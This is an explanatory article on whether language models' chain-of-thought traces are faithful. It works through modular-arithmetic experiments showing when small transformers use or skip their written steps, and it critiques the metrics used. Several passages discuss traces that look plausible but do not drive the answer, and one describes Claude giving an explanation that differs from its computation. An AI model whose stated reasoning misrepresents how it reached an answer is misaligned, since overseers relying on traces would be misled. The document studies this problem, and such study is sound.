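# Whether learned multi-step reasoning is faithful, and how models handle inconsistent intermediate results

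## What does it mean for a model's stated reasoning to be faithful?

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reply in a chat window looks like one finished block, even though each token in it took a separate run.

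Training uses the same prediction. Developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This is called next-token training, or autoregressive training. It has no separate check on whether an argument in the text is valid, so the model is trained to predict good and bad arguments alike.

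Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or trace, before they give a final answer. For example, if a candle loses 2 centimeters an hour and burns from one o'clock to five, a model may write that 5 − 1 = 4 hours and then that 2 × 4 = 8 before answering 8 centimeters. Models produce traces because a user asks for step-by-step work, because their training text contained worked solutions, or because later training rewarded it. Traces often improve the answers. They also look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people use them as one to explain an answer, find where a calculation went wrong, or watch for a model planning something harmful.

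Using a trace as such a record assumes that the answer came from the steps. Reasoning is faithful when this is so, that is, when the written steps are the ones the answer causally depends on. (The word has a second use. In work on hallucination, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, "faithfulness" often means that the output sticks to what the user supplied, which is a different matter.)

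### One sum and two routes to its answer

The candle question comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, stripped such problems down to bare arithmetic, and one of their chains will serve as the example from here on:

2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96

The expression on the left is the prompt, 18−19 is the written step, and 96 is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and 18−19 is 96 instead of −1. Each of the 97 possible answers is a single token, so one can look at the model's whole distribution over answers.

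Just before the last token, the model has the text 2×9−19 → 18−19 → and has to predict a number. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which the computation at each position can draw on every earlier position. The model can therefore use the 18 as well as the original 2 and 9.

The prompt can therefore affect the answer along two causal paths, or routes. In the first, the prompt leads the model to write the step 18−19, and the written step leads it to 96. In the second, the network works out 2×9−19 internally, and the written step does not affect the answer. A network could also use both routes at once. The output is the same string of characters in every case, and the model may be equally near-certain of 96.

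Wang and colleagues observe that a model trained only on error-free chains could fit its training data perfectly whether it learned to use the step, the prompt or a mixture of the two. We need experiments to find out what small transformers actually learn to use.

### Correct, plausible, consistent, used

It helps to keep four properties of a trace apart.

A trace is correct if its steps are true. Since 2×9 is 18, the step 18−19 is correct.

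In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They also argue that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Judges' ratings measure plausibility instead.

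A model's stated reasoning is consistent with its answer if the answer follows from the last written step. The chain 2×9−19 → 17−19 → 95 is consistent because 17−19 is 95 modulo 97, although both the step and the answer are wrong. The chain 2×9−19 → 17−19 → 96 ends on the right answer but is inconsistent.

And a step is causally used if a different step would have led to a different answer.

If a model miscalculates 2×9 as 17, writes 17−19, and then subtracts 19 from the 17 it has written, its reasoning is wrong but entirely faithful in the causal sense, because its result depends on what it wrote. Another model might get the correct final answer, 96, straight from the prompt and write 18−19 along the way. Its trace is correct, plausible and consistent, but the answer doesn't depend on it. This is the troublesome case, because the text alone doesn't show the problem. A trace that contains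 17−19 but still ends in 96 is at least suspicious, because either the answer came from somewhere other than that step or the model made a second error that cancelled the first.

Wang and colleagues define one version of faithfulness as consistency, which requires the generated step and answer to both match the true ones for every prompt. The example shows why they consider this the weaker of their two definitions. The first number of the step could take 97 values. If the model always writes the right one, a consistency check tests only that value, and how the model would behave after the other 96 remains unknown. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) makes a related distinction for longer traces, between the earlier steps that a model's prediction depends on and the earlier steps that logically support the conclusion. In the example, 18−19 arithmetically supports 96 whether or not the network's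 answer depended on it.

### Replacing the 18

To tell the routes apart, we have to change the prompt, a written step or the network's internal state and see whether the answer changes. Such a change is called an intervention. The simplest one here is to replace 18 with another number, such as 40, and leave the prompt alone. The prompt still leads to 96, but the step now leads to 40−19 = 21. A chain is inconsistent when the prompt and a step lead to different answers.

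| Text before the answer | Answer by way of the step | Answer directly from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2×9−19 → 18−19 → | 96 | 96 |
| 2×9−19 → 40−19 → | 21 | 96 |
| 2×10−19 → 18−19 → | 96 | 1 |

Any other replacement for 18 would separate the routes as well as 40 does, because subtracting 19 from different values modulo 97 always gives different results.

Wang and colleagues formalize this in their stronger definition, where f(e₁) is the true value of the prompt e₁, f₂(e₂) is the true value of the step e₂, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) is the model's answer when it has both. Perfect stepwise reasoning means that f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for every prompt and every step, including steps that don't fit the prompt. Perfect skip-step reasoning means that f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f(e₁) for every prompt and every step. A real network can fall between these extremes, with both the prompt and the step affecting its answer.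 Perfect faithfulness also requires the model to write the correct step, so the model that miscalculates 2×9 would fail. This requirement is stricter than causal use and should be treated separately.

The last row of the table changes the prompt and keeps the old step. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of change. It applies causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics, and treats the reasoning as a mediator between the problem and the answer. The direct effect is how the answer changes when the problem changes and the reasoning stays fixed. The indirect effect is how the answer changes when the problem stays fixed and the reasoning is replaced with reasoning from a different problem. A stepwise model would show a large indirect effect and no direct effect, and a skip-step model would show the reverse.

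In longer traces, the question of faithfulness applies to each step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "true thinking" if it has a real causal effect on the answer and "decorative" if it has almost none, and measures this effect by adding small random offsets to the numbers in the text. A single trace could therefore contain both kinds of step. This fits with the view of Jacovi and Goldberg, who urged well before current models existed that faithfulness be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and anyone looking for a counterexample will find one.

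### Why a trace is not by itself an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, July 2025) argues that a trace alone does not explain a model's answer, because many components of a transformer work in parallel and the network can have several ways of reaching the same result at once. A trace is a single sequence of steps, so it can capture at most one of these ways, and the others may matter just as much to the answer.

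Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it combines something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size with features that do the addition. When asked how it got the result, the model instead described carrying digits, as taught in school. This shows that a model's fluent explanation can differ from its computation. The model gave that explanation after the answer, however, so it is only indirect evidence about steps written beforehand.

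The paper also estimates how often research relies on this assumption. For the rewritten version of November 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In 18.6% of them, the method itself relied on the trace as an account of the model's computation, for instance to diagnose errors by reading it. Another 3.1% relied on it for safety purposes such as human oversight. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, but that sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much. The total of 21.7% replaced the first version's estimate of almost 25%, and it is best treated as approximate because a model assigned the categories from excerpts.

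The two versions set different requirements for a faithful trace. The first requires both correct reasoning and an accurate account of it. The second says that sound reasoning is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately, yet it still lists soundness among the criteria it calls jointly necessary. The argument rests on the causal criteria, which apply whether or not soundness is required.

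The main disagreement is over completeness. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to disclose every important cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. Any account in words has to compress a computation spread over a whole network, and an influence that the trace never mentions, such as a hint in the prompt, can still affect the answer through the trace. The later version of Barez and colleagues' paper partly addresses this by distinguishing a causal trace, whose steps affect the answer, from a faithful one, which also includes the other important paths. If a network combined the prompt and the intermediate step in 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96, its trace would be causal but incomplete. Whether that trace counts as unfaithful depends partly on how the word is defined,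 though the definition doesn't change which routes the network uses.

Not everyone who reads traces needs them to be complete. Barez and colleagues grant that a monitor can catch a harmful plan even if only part of it appears in the text, and that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems. A network might compute 2×9−19 directly, but it is less likely to be able to do that for a problem with dozens of dependent steps.

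### Measuring a change in the answer

An answer that changes from 96 to 21 is easy to interpret, but the change may be partial, with probability shifting among the 97 candidate answers. Two quantities describe this shift.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p(x), the entropy in nats is H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). If the model puts all its probability on 96, the entropy is 0. If it splits its probability equally between 96 and 21, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 97 numbers, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 97, or about 4.57 nats. Wang and colleagues use "prediction entropy" to mean the entropy of the model's distribution over the answer token, averaged over test prompts. Because it measures only spread, a model that is certain of a wrong answer also scores 0.

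Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions using the formula D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to what P favors. Suppose a model answers 96 with 99% probability when the step contains 18, and 21 with 99% probability when the step contains 40, with the remaining 1% spread evenly each time. The divergence is about 9.1 nats, while for a model that ignores the step it is 0. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. It is 4.57 nats from a certain distribution to a uniform one, but infinite in the other direction, because the certain distribution gives zero probability to answers that the uniform one allows. Wang and colleagues average the divergence between the model's answers after its own step and after a randomized one, and a value near zero means that the step has little effect.

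With other methods, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer and position. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using a single middle layer of the small open model Llama-3-8B. In the running example, a probe might recover the product 18 from the activations even if the written step contains 40. That would show that the information is present, but not that the answer depends on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in their survey of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

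Activation patching does test dependence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a network on one input and saving its activations, then running it on a similar input while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, to see how the output changes. One could save the activations at the position of the 40 and copy them into the run with 18. If the answer shifts from 96 toward 21, those activations carry the value of the step to the answer. If it stays at 96, that is weaker evidence against dependence than it seems, because a network with two routes to the answer can lose one and still use the other.

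## When does a model trained on step-by-step data use the steps it writes?

In an arithmetic experiment that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, whether a small transformer used its written steps depended largely on two properties of the training data. The network answered from its steps if steps in the training data were rarely wrong, and if the answer was easier to compute from the step than from the prompt. This section covers the experiment in detail because the researchers controlled all the data the network received.

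### Chains with deliberate errors

Each training example is a chain of the form a×b±c → d±c → o, such as 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96. Wang and colleagues drew a, b and c at random from 0 to 96, chose the plus or minus sign at random, and calculated the product d and the answer o modulo 97. They generated 2 million chains and used them to train a transformer with three layers and roughly 600,000 weights, starting from random weights. The model is small enough that one run takes about 50 minutes on a single graphics processor. Training lasted 62,500 updates of 512 chains each, or 16 passes over the data. They trained the model to predict the step and the answer, but not the prompt.

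The researchers also damaged some of the chains. With probability ε1, the prompt noise, they replaced either a or b with a random number. With probability ε2, the step noise, they replaced d. They left the answer alone, so it is always the right answer to the original prompt. With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, the example chain could turn up in four forms:

| Training chain | Share of such chains | Answer by way of the step | Answer directly from the prompt |
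|---|---|---|---|
| 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96 | 89.1% | 96 | 96 |
| 2×10−19 → 18−19 → 96 | 0.9% | 96 | 1 |
| 2×9−19 → 40−19 → 96 | 9.9% | 21 | 96 |
| 2×10−19 → 40−19 → 96 | 0.1% | 21 | 1 |

The shares ignore the small chance that a random replacement equals the original number. The rows add up to an accuracy of about 90% for a network that always answers from the step and about 99% for one that always answers from the prompt. The two noise levels therefore determine how reliable each way of answering is.

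Wang and colleagues intend the noise to represent random errors in large text collections and the ambiguity of ordinary language, but it covers only one kind of error. A slip such as taking 2×9 to be 17 usually carries through to the answer, whereas a damaged step in these data never does. Training on any damaged step therefore counts against relying on steps, while training on many of the mistakes in real worked solutions would not.

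### Four measures of unfaithfulness

The researchers' two definitions of faithfulness, by consistency and by intervention, each come with two measures. For consistency, they gave the network 1,000 test prompts and sampled a step and an answer from its own probabilities. They then calculated two versions of what they call the reasoning inconsistency ratio:

RIR1 = (chains with a wrong step and a right answer) / (chains with a wrong step)

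RIR2 = (chains with a wrong step and a right answer) / (chains with a right answer)

To intervene, they replaced d in the network's own step with a random number and compared the network's predictions before and after. Interventional distribution sensitivity (IDS) is the average KL divergence between the two answer distributions. The interventional non-flip rate (INR) is the share of prompts for which the most probable answer stays the same. High RIR1, RIR2 and INR point to unfaithful reasoning, as does low IDS.

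Six invented chains show how three of these work. Assume that the answer in the third column is also the network's most probable one.

| Prompt | Correct step and answer | Network's step and answer | Top answer after a random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×9−19 | 18−19 → 96 | 18−19 → 96 | 40−19 → 21 |
| 3×5+10 | 15+10 → 25 | 15+10 → 25 | 7+10 → 17 |
| 10×12+5 | 23+5 → 28 | 23+5 → 28 | 61+5 → 66 |
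| 4×7−8 | 28−8 → 20 | 30−8 → 22 | 55−8 → 47 |
| 5×8−3 | 40−3 → 37 | 41−3 → 38 | 90−3 → 87 |
| 6×6+1 | 36+1 → 37 | 63+1 → 37 | 12+1 → 37 |

The last three steps are wrong, and one of them is followed by a right answer, so RIR1 is 1/3. Four answers are right, and one of those follows a wrong step, so RIR2 is 1/4. Only the last prompt's answer stays the same after the replacement, so INR is 1/6.

A purely stepwise network would have an RIR1 of 0, because a wrong d always leads to a wrong answer modulo 97. Its INR would be about 0.01, because a random replacement matches the original number one time in 97. A network that ignored its steps would have an INR of 1, and its RIR1 would be close to 1 if its arithmetic were good.

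RIR1 is less reliable at low noise because it is calculated from few cases. A network that fits its training data well will write wrong steps about as often as the data contain mismatches between prompt and step. With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.001, that is roughly 11 chains in 1,000. INR uses all 1,000, so it is the better measure at low noise. RIR2 can be low even for a network that always skips its steps, if that network seldom writes a wrong one. Wang and colleagues correct for this in some comparisons by dividing RIR2 by the share of wrong steps.

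### The noise threshold

Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of four levels of prompt noise, from 0.01 to 0.5, and eight levels of step noise, from 0.001 to 0.9. They measured each network at the end of training.

For a given ε1, RIR1 and INR both stay close to zero while ε2 is low, then climb steeply once ε2 passes a certain point. That point is higher when the prompts are less reliable, so the steps must contain more errors before the network stops using them. Repeating the experiment modulo 83 gave the same pattern.

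According to the researchers, the model switches from relying on the step to relying on the prompt when ε2 is somewhat above ε1. If reliability were all that mattered, it should switch at ε2 = ε1, since the step is more reliable than the prompt only below that level. Zhong, one of the three researchers, writes in a blog post that faithful behavior persists even when ε2 is slightly larger than ε1.

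It is hard to tell how much larger the step noise must be before the network answers from the prompt. The next step-noise levels tested after 0.01 were 0.05 and 0.1. With ε1 = 0.01, the network trained at ε2 = 0.1 ended up answering from the prompt, so the threshold lies between 0.01 and 0.1, a tenfold range. In related runs at ε1 = 0.1, changing only the random seed sometimes changed whether the network ended up using the prompt or the steps. The evidence for a threshold therefore looks solid, but its exact position is uncertain.

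Low scores also don't prove stepwise reasoning. When both noise levels were 0.1, the trained network used both routes and spread its probability widely whenever they disagreed. Replacing the step in such a network would usually change its top answer, if only because no answer stands out, and the network would rarely give the right answer after a wrong step. INR and RIR1 would both be low even though the prompt was affecting the answer. Some of the apparent persistence of stepwise reasoning above ε2 = ε1 could be this mixed behavior. The KL divergence between the network's answers and those of a perfectly stepwise one can distinguish mixed from stepwise behavior, and by that measure the network trained with ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.01 was stepwise by the end of training.

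The threshold may also change with the length of training. At some noise levels, a network uses its steps at first and stops using them later, so measuring after 10,000 updates could give a different threshold. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, found a similar change in models that reason in hidden states instead of text. Accuracy rose while answers responded less to edits of the required reasoning path.

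### Why error-free data lead to stepwise reasoning

Most surprisingly, the networks trained without any noise had an INR of about zero, even though either route would have fitted their data perfectly. Replacing the step changed the answer almost every time.

IDS helps rule out the mixed behavior here. Without noise it was 24.7 nats, which means that after the replacement, the network typically gave its earlier answer a probability of about 2 in 100 billion. A network that reacted to an unexpected step by spreading its probability evenly over all 97 numbers would score only about 4.6.

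Wang and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias, the tendency of neural network training to find simple rules before complicated ones. Getting 96 from 18−19 takes one operation on two numbers, while getting it from 2×9−19 takes two operations on three numbers. If training finds the one-operation rule first and this rule already predicts every answer, no error remains that would lead the network to learn a different rule. When the steps contain a few errors, switching to the prompt would improve the network's predictions, but perhaps too little for it to switch within the training run. On this view, that is why the threshold lies above ε1.

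The network must learn to multiply anyway to write d, so learning the multiplication table cannot be what makes skipping d harder. The difficulty may be getting the product to the position where the network predicts the answer while leaving enough layers to add or subtract c. A five-layer network trained with ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1 switched to using the prompt within 10,000 updates, much sooner than the three-layer one. This fits the idea that depth is the limiting factor, though a larger network could also switch sooner for other reasons.

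#### Making the prompt harder

If simplicity is the reason, networks should keep using their written steps for longer when the prompt is harder but the step is still easy. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts of the form (a+b)×c−d, which contain three operations. The written step gives the result of the first two, which leaves one operation for the answer.

With ε1 fixed at 0.01, the networks trained on the harder prompts tolerated more step noise before they began to skip, as the explanation predicts. The difference appeared in both RIR1 and INR. The researchers conclude that large gaps in difficulty between successive steps encourage faithful reasoning.

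However, besides adding an operation, the researchers reduced the modulus from 97 to 29 and used four numbers instead of three in the harder prompts. This raised the number of different prompts for every different step from 97 to 29², or 841. The step therefore became easier relative to the prompt, both because it needs fewer operations and because the network sees each particular step far more often than each particular prompt.

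#### Swapping the prompt and the step

A second test deals with position. In a normal chain the step stands right before the answer, so a network might use it merely because it is the nearest expression. To check, Wang and colleagues trained a network on error-free chains in the opposite order:

18−19 → 2×9−19 → 96

Now the simple expression is the prompt and the complicated one is the written step. The researchers still intervened on the simple expression by replacing the 18.

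| Order | RIR1 | RIR2 | IDS | INR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Swapped | 1.00 | 0.99 | 26.0 | about 0 |

IDS and INR barely moved. The answer still depended on 18−19, even though 2×9−19 now stood between it and the answer, so nearness does not explain the result. (The paper's commentary on these numbers has the two RIR values the wrong way round.)

The jump in RIR from 0 to about 1 means less than it seems, because even a flawless network would have an RIR2 of about 0.99 in the swapped order. There, the network has to write a product that equals 18 modulo 97, and 96 pairs of numbers do. If it writes 3×6−19 where the original chain has 2×9−19, the arithmetic is correct but the step counts as wrong. A flawless network would match the original pair only about once in 96 tries. IDS and INR provide the evidence about which expression the network uses.

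The network trained on swapped chains saw no errors, yet it ignored the step it wrote, which Wang and colleagues call skip-step reasoning. Clean data therefore do not guarantee that a network will use its steps. In the normal order, clean data lead the network to use its step because the step is the easier expression. Zhong suggests that low-noise traces may turn pattern-matching models into causal reasoners, but notes that this is untested outside the synthetic task. The result with swapped chains suggests that each step must also make the rest of the problem easier.

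### What counts as simple?

Both tests support a preference for the easier route, but they leave open what makes it easier. Experiments from other groups bear on this.

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) used similar noise. They gave transformers strings of zeros and ones with some bits flipped at random, but kept each original string's label. They measured a rule's complexity by its sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that alter its output, averaged over all inputs. In one experiment, they chose a target rule for which a much less sensitive rule had nearly the same accuracy on the noisy data. The transformers converged on the less sensitive rule. When the researchers added a reward for sensitivity to the training objective, the transformers could learn the target rule, but only in a narrow range of settings.

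This is stronger evidence than the three-operation test in one respect, because Peters and colleagues changed the bias directly and kept the data the same. It shows that a preference for simple rules can decide which of two similarly accurate rules a transformer learns, but not that the number of arithmetic operations is the right measure of simplicity.

What looks simple on paper may be a poor guide to what a transformer learns early. In *Shattered Compositionality*, a paper from the same group as the chain experiment, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers. People start with the units because carries move from right to left, but the transformers learned the leading digit first and the units last. Writing the sum backward, with the units first, should have made the human order easier, but the transformers kept the same learning order and took longer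 to learn. Zhao and colleagues argue that transformers first learn whatever statistical association in the data is easiest to fit.

Repetition is another possible explanation. The original task allows about 1.8 million different prompts, so with 2 million training chains each prompt appears about once on average, and around a third never appear. There are only 18,818 different steps, and each appears about 106 times. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) gives a reason to think repetition matters. It trained transformers on parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones, using 18-bit strings and a fixed number of updates. With 8,000 training examples, a transformer reached 76% accuracy on new strings. With 80,000, the greater variety slowed learning so much that accuracy was still at chance when training ended, even on the training strings.

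A network in the arithmetic experiment could therefore learn the step route first because its training repeats the same few thousand steps. Neither the harder prompts nor the swap can distinguish this from the one-operation explanation, because in both the simple expression also repeats more often. Drawing the prompts from a small fixed pool, so that they recur as often as the steps, could separate the two explanations. If the network still relied on the step, repetition would not be the reason.

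#### Why there would be a threshold at all

A tendency toward simple rules does not by itself say when a complicated rule should win. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate it. They treat learning as compression, in which the total cost of a rule p is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each answer because the rule predicts it imperfectly. A complicated rule beats a simple one when the bits it saves per example, multiplied by N, exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits whose colors and small watermarks also gave clues to the label. As the training data grew, the networks switched between clues in the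 predicted order.

By this argument, using the prompt in the arithmetic chains has no benefit when ε2 = ε1, and the benefit grows as ε2 rises above ε1. The network should switch to the prompt once the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, which would produce a threshold above ε1, as Wang and colleagues report.

With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.05, answering from the prompt instead of the step would save about 0.47 bits per chain, or roughly 930,000 bits over the 2 million chains. Encoding the multiplication table modulo 97 takes only about 62,000 bits. By this rough estimate, skipping the step should save more bits than the table takes once ε2 is slightly over 0.012. If models still use the step when ε2 is well above that, description length can't be the whole explanation, and the time it takes to learn each route must also matter. An experiment with more values of ε2 just above ε1, and with different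 lengths of training, could show how much each contributes.

The formula also implies that more data should bring the threshold closer to ε1, because even a small saving per chain then adds up.

#### When there is no easy way to skip

On problems at the far end of the scale, a model cannot realistically skip the steps. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested pretrained language models on a task where they track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. When the models had to answer without writing any steps, even the capable ones performed at chance with four or more swaps.

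Xin then replaced one arrangement in the written steps with a wrong one and let the model continue. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters followed the altered step through to the answer 97% to 100% of the time. Those with 0.6 billion did so only 16% to 18% of the time, largely because they could not track the boxes reliably. Across 25 models, those whose own steps were more accurate also followed altered steps more often (correlation 0.99).

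This fits the pattern in the small transformers, since a large gap in difficulty goes with heavy use of the steps. However, it does not test simplicity bias, because a model with only one workable method will use it whatever its biases are.

### Do shortcuts make a network skip its steps?

A prompt can also contain something that makes the steps unnecessary. Wang and colleagues have in mind cues such as a remark that a famous professor favors option C, which can lead a language model to choose C and then write reasoning to match. To imitate this, they changed the task to

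(a±b)×c → d×c → o

and worked modulo 38. Because 38 is 2×19, some values of c restrict the possible answers. They treated c = 0, c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts, on the grounds that the answer is then likely to be 0.

How likely can be worked out exactly, since d is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 37:

- If c = 0, the answer is always 0.
- If c = 19, the answer is 0 when d is even and 19 when d is odd, so it is 0 half the time.
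- If c = 2, the answer is 0 only when d is 0 or 19, which happens 1 time in 19.

So the first case is a perfect shortcut and the second is a good one, but the third is hardly a shortcut, because an answer of 0 is just as likely when c is 4, 6 or any other even number except 0.

With ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, INR was higher on the shortcut prompts than on the full test set. (One sentence in the main text reports the opposite, but it conflicts with the INR plot's caption and the appendix.) RIR1 was also higher, and IDS was lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts lead the network to skip its steps.

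The measurements do not establish this, because a network that never skips steps would show the same gap. In the step 7×0, for example, replacing the 7 with any other number leaves the correct answer at 0, so a purely stepwise network keeps its answer, and INR counts this as a sign of unfaithfulness. When c = 19, half of all replacements leave the answer unchanged, and when c = 2, 1 in 19 do. Averaged over the three values, a purely stepwise network would have an INR of about 0.52 on the shortcut prompts, compared with about 0.08 over all values of c.

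The other measures have the same problem. If a stepwise network writes a random wrong d, it still reaches the right answer about 50% of the time on the shortcut prompts and about 5% of the time overall, so RIR1 rises even though the network skips no steps. IDS falls because many of the replacements should have no effect.

The shortcut also differs from the professor's remark, which appears in the prompt and has nothing to do with the correct answer. The number c also appears in the written step, and c = 0 does make the answer 0. A network that answers 0 because of the 0 in 7×0 is using the step correctly, even if the 7 has no effect on its output.

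To show that shortcuts cause skipping, the researchers would have to compare each measured INR with the value expected from a stepwise network for the same c. An INR of 0.6 would be weak evidence of skipping when c = 19, because a stepwise network would be expected to score 0.5. When c = 2, the same INR would mean that the network was ignoring most changes to its step.

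## What does such a model answer when the prompt and the step disagree?

Wang and colleagues also tested their networks every 1,000 updates during training, using 1,000 new prompts each time. They followed one run most closely, with ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1, so that about one training prompt in 100 and one step in 10 contained a random number. When the prompt and the step disagreed, the network in that run at first answered from the step, then gave no clear answer, and finally answered from the prompt.

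### Four phases of one run

Take the chain 2×9−19 → 40−19 →, where the step leads to 21 and the prompt to 96.

The network learns the format first, and within about 1,000 updates it puts operators and arrows in the right places. It has not yet learned the arithmetic, so it has no basis for choosing between 21 and 96.

The second phase is stepwise reasoning. The network has learned to add and subtract, and it answers 21.

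Next comes what Wang and colleagues call the mixed mode. They describe it with a formula:

f̂₂(e₁, e₂) ≈ c(e₁, e₂) × f₂(e₂) + (1 − c(e₁, e₂)) × U

Here c is 1 if the prompt and the step lead to the same answer and 0 if they don't, and U is a random number from 0 to 96, each equally likely. In the example, f(e₁) is 96 and f₂(e₂) is 21, so c is 0 and only U remains. Every number, including 21 and 96, has a probability of 1/97, or about 1%. If the step contains 18 instead of 40, c is 1 and the network confidently answers 96.

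In the last phase, skip-step reasoning, the network answers 96 whatever the step contains.

| Phase | Answer after 18−19 | Answer after 40−19 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | no arithmetic yet | no arithmetic yet |
| Stepwise | 96 | 21 |
| Mixed | 96 | all 97 numbers about equally likely |
| Skip-step | 96 | 96 |

Under the formula, 21 and 96 become no more likely than the other 95 numbers even though both have some support, whereas the name "mixed" could suggest that the network gives each of them half the probability. Wang and colleagues interpret the behavior the formula describes as implicit self-verification, since a network can respond this way only if its output depends on whether the two results match. Zhong (2026), in *emergent reasoning*, connects it to the way large language models check their own reasoning.

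### How well do the measurements support the phases?

The most direct evidence comes from three KL divergences. Wang and colleagues used them to compare the network's answers with those of a perfectly stepwise model, with those of a perfectly skip-step model, and with a uniform distribution. They made the last comparison only on inconsistent chains.

Early in the run, the network was closer to stepwise reasoning than to skip-step reasoning or a uniform distribution. Its divergence from stepwise reasoning then rose, while its divergence from uniform fell to roughly zero. By the end, it was closest to skip-step reasoning.

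The drop to near zero rules out the compromise. A network that split its probability evenly between 21 and 96 would have an entropy of 0.69 nats, which would leave it 3.88 nats away from uniform. (The heights of the other two curves are harder to interpret. The printed formula gives infinity if the network assigns any probability at all to a number other than the reference answer, so the plotted values must involve some adjustment.)

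Accuracy gives weaker support. It reached about 90% in the stepwise phase, stayed flat through the mixed mode and then climbed to about 99%. The two levels match the reliability of the steps and of the prompts, respectively. The mixed formula predicts about 89%, because 89.1% of the chains are undamaged and the network can only guess on the rest. The flat curve fits that prediction, but it would also be flat if the network had remained stepwise. So accuracy shows when the network switched to the prompt but is little evidence of what happened just before.

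#### Why entropy rose while the loss fell

As the network entered the mixed mode, its prediction entropy rose temporarily. The training loss (its error on the training data) kept falling, and most of its sharp drops came at the transitions between phases.

A network can predict better by becoming less certain. Its loss on one answer is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. In this run, a contradiction usually means that the step is damaged, so the right answer to the example chain is usually 96. If a stepwise network is confident in 21 and gives 96 a chance of only 1 in 10,000, its loss when the answer is 96 is 9.2 nats. A uniform distribution would cut that loss by about half, to 4.57 nats.

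But this explanation requires the stepwise network to be overconfident. If a network is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often its answers are right, its average entropy equals its average loss on the same data, so one can't rise while the other falls. A calibrated stepwise network would give the step's answer a probability of about 90% and spread the other 10% over the remaining numbers. Its entropy and loss would both be about 0.78 nats. Under the mixed formula, entropy would be about zero on the 89% of chains that are consistent and 4.57 nats on the other 11%, for an average of 0.50. By this calculation, entropy on the training chains should have fallen.

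Overconfidence is one possible reason the entropy rose. Another is that the two curves describe different data. Wang and colleagues calculated entropy after steps the network had written itself, while the loss was calculated on the training chains and also includes the network's predictions of the step. A network that has not yet mastered multiplication will write more wrong steps than the training data contain. If more than about 17% of its steps were wrong when it entered the mixed mode, its average entropy would exceed 0.78 even though its predictions on the training chains were improving. The size of the rise would then depend partly on how well the network multiplies.

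The divergence from uniform, which equals ln 97 minus the entropy, avoids most of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues calculated it only on inconsistent chains, so the proportion of such chains doesn't affect it. Its near-zero value is therefore better evidence for the mixed mode than the rise in average entropy, which they emphasize more.

### Other noise levels

When both noise levels were 0.1, the network entered the mixed mode and was still there when training ended. Wang and colleagues first say this happens because combining the prompt and the step gives the smallest loss at these noise levels, but their appendix corrects this explanation. The network's divergence from the best possible predictor for the noisy data never reached zero. That predictor does combine the two expressions, but on an inconsistent chain it still favors the two candidate answers over the other 95.

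They suspect that the network was stuck at a local minimum or saddle point, where small changes to the weights bring little improvement even though better weights exist. If so, the mixed mode might change into something else after much longer training. They also expect such sticking points to be more common when ε1 and ε2 are close.

The run with ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.01, which ended in stepwise reasoning, came close to the best possible predictor. According to the caption to the KL curves, the same run went through the first three phases, which would include the mixed mode. The two accounts would be consistent if the model briefly entered the mixed mode and then returned to stepwise reasoning, but Wang and colleagues do not describe such a return.

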